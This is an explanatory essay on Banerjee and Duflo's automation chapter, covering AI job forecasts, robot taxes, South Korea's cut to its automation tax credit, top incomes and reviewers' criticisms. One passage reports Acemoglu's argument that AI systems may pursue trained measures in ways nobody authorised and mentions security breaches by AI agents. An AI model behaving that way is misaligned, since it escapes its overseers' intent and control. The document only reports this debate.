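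Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is on leave at Anthropic, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years". He explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that, in the past, a firm that bought more machines usually still needed people to work with them. He worries that if AI can do those people's work too, firms could expand by adding machines alone, and the economy could grow while workers matter less to it.

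Payroll data up to 2026 cannot refute Korinek's forecast, because it concerns systems more powerful than the ones firms have used so far. Nor can the data refute the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, because the five years have not passed. Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to examine their forecasts carefully but does not make them wrong.

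In July 2026, Korinek, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues organised a public statement that called for urgent preparation and warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Acemoglu signed despite his own forecast. He said he wanted to redirect AI to benefit workers, a goal that makes sense whether change takes five years or thirty.

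Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disagrees with Acemoglu on different grounds. In a 2025 lecture, *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?*, he criticised the model in which machines and people compete for each task and the cheaper one gets it. Gans says this model rests on a "Lump of AI" fallacy and leaves out what AI can do. If he is right, the chapter's theory is a better guide to welding robots than to software that does part of a task and leaves a person to finish it.

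The economists Acemoglu and Gans debated AI publicly in October 2026, and Gans collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu argued that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence", systems that pursue the measures they were trained on in ways nobody authorised. He pointed to recent security breaches by AI agents and wanted to confine AI to safe uses. Gans answered that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. He objected that confinement would prevent experiments and leave discovery to a few companies. He thought people could learn to manage AI's faults as they manage one another's.

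Gans applies the same reasoning to jobs in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy. He argues that nobody can tell in a laboratory whether AI will replace workers, so faster adoption would reveal the harm sooner and bring the benefits earlier. The argument is strongest when people can undo the damage once they discover it. The "stickiness" that Banerjee described is a reason to doubt it, because someone who misses the first few years of a career may not catch up after a firm changes its mind about AI.

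### Banerjee on poorer countries

Neither Banerjee nor Duflo has clearly revised the chapter's view, and it is unclear whether the AI systems of the past few years have changed their minds about jobs. The preface they added to the paperback in 2021 dealt mainly with the pandemic, and its endnotes cite nothing on AI. The first endnote cites a study of how well economists forecast recessions, so they were still interested in the profession's mistakes.

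Banerjee extended the argument to poorer countries soon after the book came out. In a December 2019 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Abhijit Banerjee on Theory, Practice, and India*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about premature deindustrialisation, Dani Rodrik's idea that poor countries are building factories too late, after automation has removed many of the jobs that once created a middle class. Banerjee said the question was beyond his competence but his instinct was to agree. He added that design, branding and safety checks now account for most of the price of many goods, and that the worker who makes a ten-dollar toy might get 40 cents of it.

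Banerjee thought the important thing was a supply of middle-skilled jobs that people with a poor education could learn to do, and he was not convinced that a country needed factories in particular. Call centres had provided such jobs in India, where small towns are full of English classes for ambitious people with only a high school education. He saw no reason why services could not do what manufacturing had done, except that "the services are also where automation is hitting".

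He said this three years before ChatGPT. Customer service is now among the occupations where young Americans' employment has since fallen most noticeably. American payroll data don't show what is happening to call centres in India, but an Indian school leaver who loses that route into the middle class would probably have fewer alternatives than an American graduate.

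## What remedies does it offer, and what did reviewers say?

Banerjee and Duflo favour research into technology that creates work, discuss ways to slow automation that only replaces people, and support high taxes on very high incomes. They think governments have a reason to intervene because a firm that automates counts the wages it saves but ignores the unemployment it causes. Banerjee has mistakenly cited South Korea as introducing a robot tax in 2017, when it actually cut a tax break for buying automated equipment. Reviewers mostly praised the book but wrote very little about its treatment of automation.

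### When taxes favour a worse machine

Taxes can widen the gap between what is profitable for a firm and what benefits society. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that American taxes do this in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), published after the book. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour has been about 25 percent for forty years, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to about 5 percent, according to the summary in Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*. One cause is bonus depreciation, which lets businesses deduct much of a machine's cost at once instead of over its useful life, as Brookings' *Does the U.S. tax code favor automation?* explains.

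In this example, ten workers would do a job for 100 in take-home pay, and a machine for the same job costs 110 to build and run. For simplicity, the table adds each tax to the cost.

| | Ten workers | Machine, 5% tax | Machine, 15% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Tax | 25 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Cost to the firm | 125 | 115.5 | 126.5 |

At the recent rate of 5 percent, the firm saves 9.5 by buying the machine, even though the machine costs more than the workers before tax. At the 1990s rate, the firm would have kept the workers.

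Whether society loses depends on what the ten workers do next. If they stay out of work, the firm gains 9.5, the government loses 19.5 in tax, and the workers lose their pay. If they all find equally good jobs, the government still collects 25 in tax from their new employers, plus 5.5 on the machine, and nobody is worse off. The Tax Foundation makes this objection about self-checkout machines, arguing that Acemoglu and colleagues leave out the productive things cashiers could do instead. The objection is fair where jobs are plentiful, but in the American towns with the most robots, most people left without work stopped looking for it.

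Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that capital and labour are about equally sensitive to taxes, according to BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology*. This challenges the usual defence of low taxes on capital, which is that investment falls sharply when taxes rise while people keep working. In their model, the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. If governments cannot or will not make a change that large, smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. Only in that case would a special tax on automation help, so their paper supports a robot tax as a second choice.

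*How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, disputes their comparison of tax rates and warns that higher taxes on machinery would hold back wages. The warning has some force against a tax on all machinery, because machines that save a lot of money create work elsewhere, but less against ending a special write-off that makes poor machines profitable.

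### Steering research and protecting workers

Banerjee and Duflo contrast research that creates work, such as home recovery equipment, with research that removes it, such as software that approves insurance claims. The contrast is less clear than it looks, because home equipment could reduce work for hospital nurses and claims software could make insurance cheaper. An invention's effect depends on how much it saves and what new work it creates, and a government that funds research can only guess at both. The government could still ask applicants what their invention would let workers do that they cannot do now.

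The Indian economist Barua (2026), in *The Case For a Robot Tax*, makes a similar distinction for countries with plenty of labour. He welcomes AI that frees public officials from paperwork so that they can run and monitor programmes better, but doubts that India gains much from automating a textile factory. Low wages would normally discourage firms from automating, but Barua warns that firms may automate anyway if AI companies sell below cost at first to win a large market.

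Another idea is to reserve automation for the jobs people least want. Das reports a poll in which strong partisans on both sides of American politics agreed that machines should concentrate on "dangerous and dirty" work. This rule would not have prevented the losses that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured, because the welding, painting and lifting that factory robots mostly do is often dangerous or dirty. Whole towns depended on that work.

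Governments can also make dismissal harder. Banerjee and Duflo cite Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole's argument that uncertainty about the outcome of a dismissal could make unemployment worse, but reply in an endnote that European countries that loosened their dismissal laws do not appear to have lower unemployment. Even if these laws do no harm, they mainly protect people who already have jobs. German plants that installed robots kept their workers and hired fewer young people, whom a law against dismissal would not have helped.

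There is better evidence for helping people after they lose a job. In their interview with Fitch, Banerjee and Duflo described Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. It extends unemployment insurance for up to three years while people retrain, and pays up to $10,000 a year for the training. The economist Ben Hyman compared applicants who happened to get lenient caseworkers with those who got strict ones, and found that the first group earned $50,000 more over the next ten years. But the regions hurt most by trade received only 23 cents a head from the programme, while they lost $549 a head in income.

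The Center for Global Development's reviewer asks why people who lose jobs to Chinese workers should get more help than the far larger number who lose them to other Americans, robots or changing tastes. Even by a high estimate, trade with China cost 300,000 jobs a year between 1991 and 2011, and American employers lay off or discharge more than sixty times as many people each year. This is a good objection, and a programme open to everyone would also spare officials from having to decide whether imports or a machine caused each layoff, though it would cost much more.

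### What would a robot tax cover?

The best-known advocate of a robot tax is Bill Gates, whose 2017 interview Banerjee and Duflo cite. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reports that Gates pointed out that governments tax the income of someone who does $50,000 worth of factory work, and said they should tax a robot that does the same job at a similar level. He wanted the tax to pay for retraining and to slow automation. These aims conflict, since a robot that the tax deters raises no revenue. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called the argument "profoundly misguided" and said that a high enough tax would stop firms from making robots. The European Parliament rejected the idea in the same month as Gates's interview.

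A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, quotes the international standard, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several jobs and move along at least three axes. A tax based on that definition would miss the insurance software that Banerjee and Duflo object to, and firms could avoid it by buying simpler machines built for one task. A broader definition might include tractors, spreadsheets and their own example of home recovery equipment. Gates's version also requires somebody to decide which worker each robot replaced, but a factory that opened with robots never had workers for them to replace.

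Employment subsidies avoid the definition problem because they make workers cheaper instead of making machines more expensive. According to Varoufakis's *My review of Banerjee & Duflo's latest book* (2019), Banerjee and Duflo support paying firms in declining areas to keep older workers. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly find that lower taxes on labour could raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts between 2000 and 2018 did.

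The drawback of cutting taxes on work is the lost revenue. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), which opposes taxes on AI, notes that personal income taxes provide about a quarter of tax revenue in OECD countries and social security contributions a similar share. If AI greatly reduced wages, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help, and the tax cuts would add to the shortfall.

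### What South Korea did

South Korea had a tax credit, due to expire at the end of 2017, that let firms subtract part of the cost of new automated equipment from their corporate tax. Yoon reported at the time that the government proposed to extend the credit at lower rates, and that an industry source said the plan was "not about a direct tax on robots". Das nevertheless writes that South Korea announced the world's first robot tax in 2017, and Banerjee told Hindustan Times in 2019 that it was the first country to declare that firms must pay a tax if they replace people with machines.

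| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm that earns $400,000 before tax and spends $100,000 on automation. The reform raised its tax bill from $91,000 to $93,000. Without the credit the firm would have owed $96,000, so the government still subsidised its automation after the reform.

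The cut also had little to do with replacing workers. It applied whether or not anyone lost a job, and, according to RegFollower, the government planned to reduce large companies' credits for research, environmental protection and safety equipment as well. Braun attributes the reform to a new government that wanted to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete.

Cutting a subsidy raises the price of a robot, as a tax would, so the reform still offers some evidence about robot taxes. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* that automation fell sharply in industries where the reform affected many firms. Braun's thesis, which contains a version of the same study, reports a 28 percent fall in robot installations relative to the same industries in Japan.

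A 28 percent reduction is a surprisingly large response to a price increase of about 2 percent. Braun suggests that the wider policy change also affected what firms expected from the government. Japanese installations vary a lot from year to year, which makes the comparison less reliable. The reform probably reduced automation, but it may not explain the whole reduction.

The effect on jobs is less clear. On average, affected firms showed no statistically significant increase in employment. Firms with easy access to money hired more people, and their sales and profits improved, which Holtmann and colleagues take as a sign that the old credit had encouraged wasteful automation. Firms short of money invested less. Braun also cites a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell.

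The better results at firms with money are the closest thing here to direct evidence of excessive automation. ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026) instead emphasises the fall in installations and the lack of an average gain in jobs. Both readings have some support, since the reform seems to have prevented some bad investments but did not clearly create jobs overall, and it left firms with little cash worse off. The ITIF paper also gives the cut for large firms as from 7 to 3 percent, when it was from 3 to 1.

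The argument continues in South Korea, where a 2025 opinion piece in The Korea Times opposes new proposals for robot taxes and for "token taxes" on the use of AI, and calls for raising the investment credit to 10 percent. It argues that productivity growth is unrelated to overall unemployment because firms and customers spend what they save. That may be true of a country over many years, but it does not help a town whose factory stops hiring.

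### Top pay and ordinary wages

Banerjee and Duflo blame finance, executive pay and tax cuts for much of the rise in top incomes, so they call high tax rates on very high incomes "perfectly sensible". Das objects that their evidence only "hints" that cutting those rates increases inequality before tax. This objection is partly right.

The chapter cites Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, who found that the share of income going to the top 1 percent rose most in rich countries that cut their top tax rates most. But the United States and Britain also had growing financial sectors and weaker unions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of taxes. Lower rates also give rich people less reason to hide income, so their recorded incomes can rise even if their pay does not.

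The evidence is stronger against the idea that lower taxes raised top managers' pay by leading them to produce more. Banerjee and Duflo told Fitch that the American and British tax cuts did not really raise growth relative to most of Europe. Companies also reward chief executives for luck, so it is reasonable to doubt that the highest salaries reflect productivity. But nobody has shown how much of the rise in those salaries the tax cuts caused.

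If high tax rates hold down top pay, they will not raise much money. Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million and pays 40 percent tax on everything above $1 million, which comes to $3.6 million. If the government raises the rate to 70 percent and the company responds by cutting the salary to $2 million, that tax falls to $0.7 million, although the company may pay more tax on its profits.

Banerjee and Duflo accept this consequence. They told Fitch that even the merely rich and the middle class would eventually have to pay more, as they do in Europe, and that governments should first win trust by spending the money from the super-rich on programmes that visibly work. Das doubts that citizens will develop this trust when money leaks from public programmes, as the book acknowledges it does. That is an obstacle to expensive remedies such as wage subsidies and retraining.

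Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work may seem to contradict the chapter's emphasis on top pay. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), they attribute 50 to 70 percent of changes in the American wage structure over four decades to automation. Groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly fell behind other groups. This pattern remained when they accounted for the decline of unions and changes in market power. They also found that automation can greatly increase wage inequality while raising productivity only modestly, which fits the chapter's concern about so-so automation.

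But they compared the pay of large groups, while Banerjee and Duflo were explaining incomes at the very top. If 10,000 college graduates earn an average of $100,000 and one of them, a chief executive, gets a $10 million raise, the group's average rises by only $1,000, or 1 percent. The raise would hardly affect a comparison between graduates and factory workers, but it would greatly affect the share of income going to the richest. Automation can therefore explain much of the pay gap between graduates and machinists without explaining why bankers' pay soared.

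The two kinds of inequality also need different remedies. A 70 percent tax on top incomes would not restore a machinist's wage, and better-designed machines would have little effect on pay in finance. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding suggests that automation is more to blame for ordinary workers' wages than a reader might conclude from the chapter, because so many of its notes are about the rich.

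### What reviewers said

Most of the praise is for the book as a whole. Shruti Patel, writing for the LSE Review of Books, admired its humility about what economists know. Kaul, in *'Good Economics for Hard Times' is an excellent ready reckoner*, liked its nuance and clear writing. Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, called it an excellent antidote to politicians who exploit distrust of economists, and thought its greatest contribution was correcting false claims about subjects such as migration. The Center for Global Development's reviewer agreed with nearly all of its policy proposals.

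Little of this praise applies directly to "Player Piano". For instance, Patel and Das both describe randomised trials as central to the book's method, but none of the chapter's notes on automation cites one. Reviewers wrote at most a few short paragraphs about automation, and none examined the robot research in detail.

Patel's one criticism was that the policy answers, such as certain training programmes, seemed "beside the point", and that the history of technology, politics and inequality was enough to make the case. This undervalues the remedies. History can show that displaced workers may suffer for decades, but Hyman's research gives a government a reason to fund retraining. The Russian sociologist Мещерякова (2020), in *Социальные последствия липкой экономики* (The Social Consequences of a Sticky Economy), complains with better reason that the book spends more time on diagnosis than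 on treatment. On robots, at least, Banerjee and Duflo explain the harm more fully than how a tax would work.

Kaul was impressed by the history. He quotes the book's statement that British blue-collar wages almost halved between 1755 and 1802 and returned to their earlier level only in 1820. Machines cannot have caused all of that fall, because much of it came before factories employed many people, and war and bad harvests pushed up food prices in the 1790s. The weavers who lost their trade to power looms are a better example of the harm machines did.

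The Center for Global Development's reviewer doubted that trade and automation explain the rise of populism. Prejudice in the United States has declined over a long period while economic anxiety reportedly grew. The share of non-black Americans who would oppose a close relative marrying a black person fell from 63 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2016. Racial segregation was still legal in the 1950s, when inequality was falling. The places that switched to Donald Trump in 2016 had not suffered unusual economic harm since 2012.

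These facts count against the simple account in which job losses made people more prejudiced and that prejudice changed their votes, but economic conditions may still have had some influence. Four years is a short period, and many factory towns had lost their jobs well before 2012. Hardship could also make people vote on prejudices they already held, without making them more prejudiced. Banerjee and Duflo's position is mixed, since they accept that worry about migration has "more to do with identity than economic anxiety". The chapter's evidence on political polarisation concerns imports from China, so the objection applies more strongly to robots than to trade.

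Varoufakis made the most radical criticism. He thought that social justice and action on climate change would require spending at least 5 percent of national income, and that a wealth tax like Elizabeth Warren's could raise no more than 1 percent. He complained that Banerjee and Duflo do not say where the rest would come from. But they do have an answer, which is to tax ordinary earners more, although this is politically difficult.

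Varoufakis also complains that Banerjee and Duflo avoid the question of who owns robots and AI. Ownership matters if machines take a growing share of work, because their owners receive the income. Banerjee and Duflo would tax some of that income after the owners receive it. Varoufakis wants to reconsider the property rights, but he does not explain in his review what should replace them or how the change would help a worker who has lost a job.
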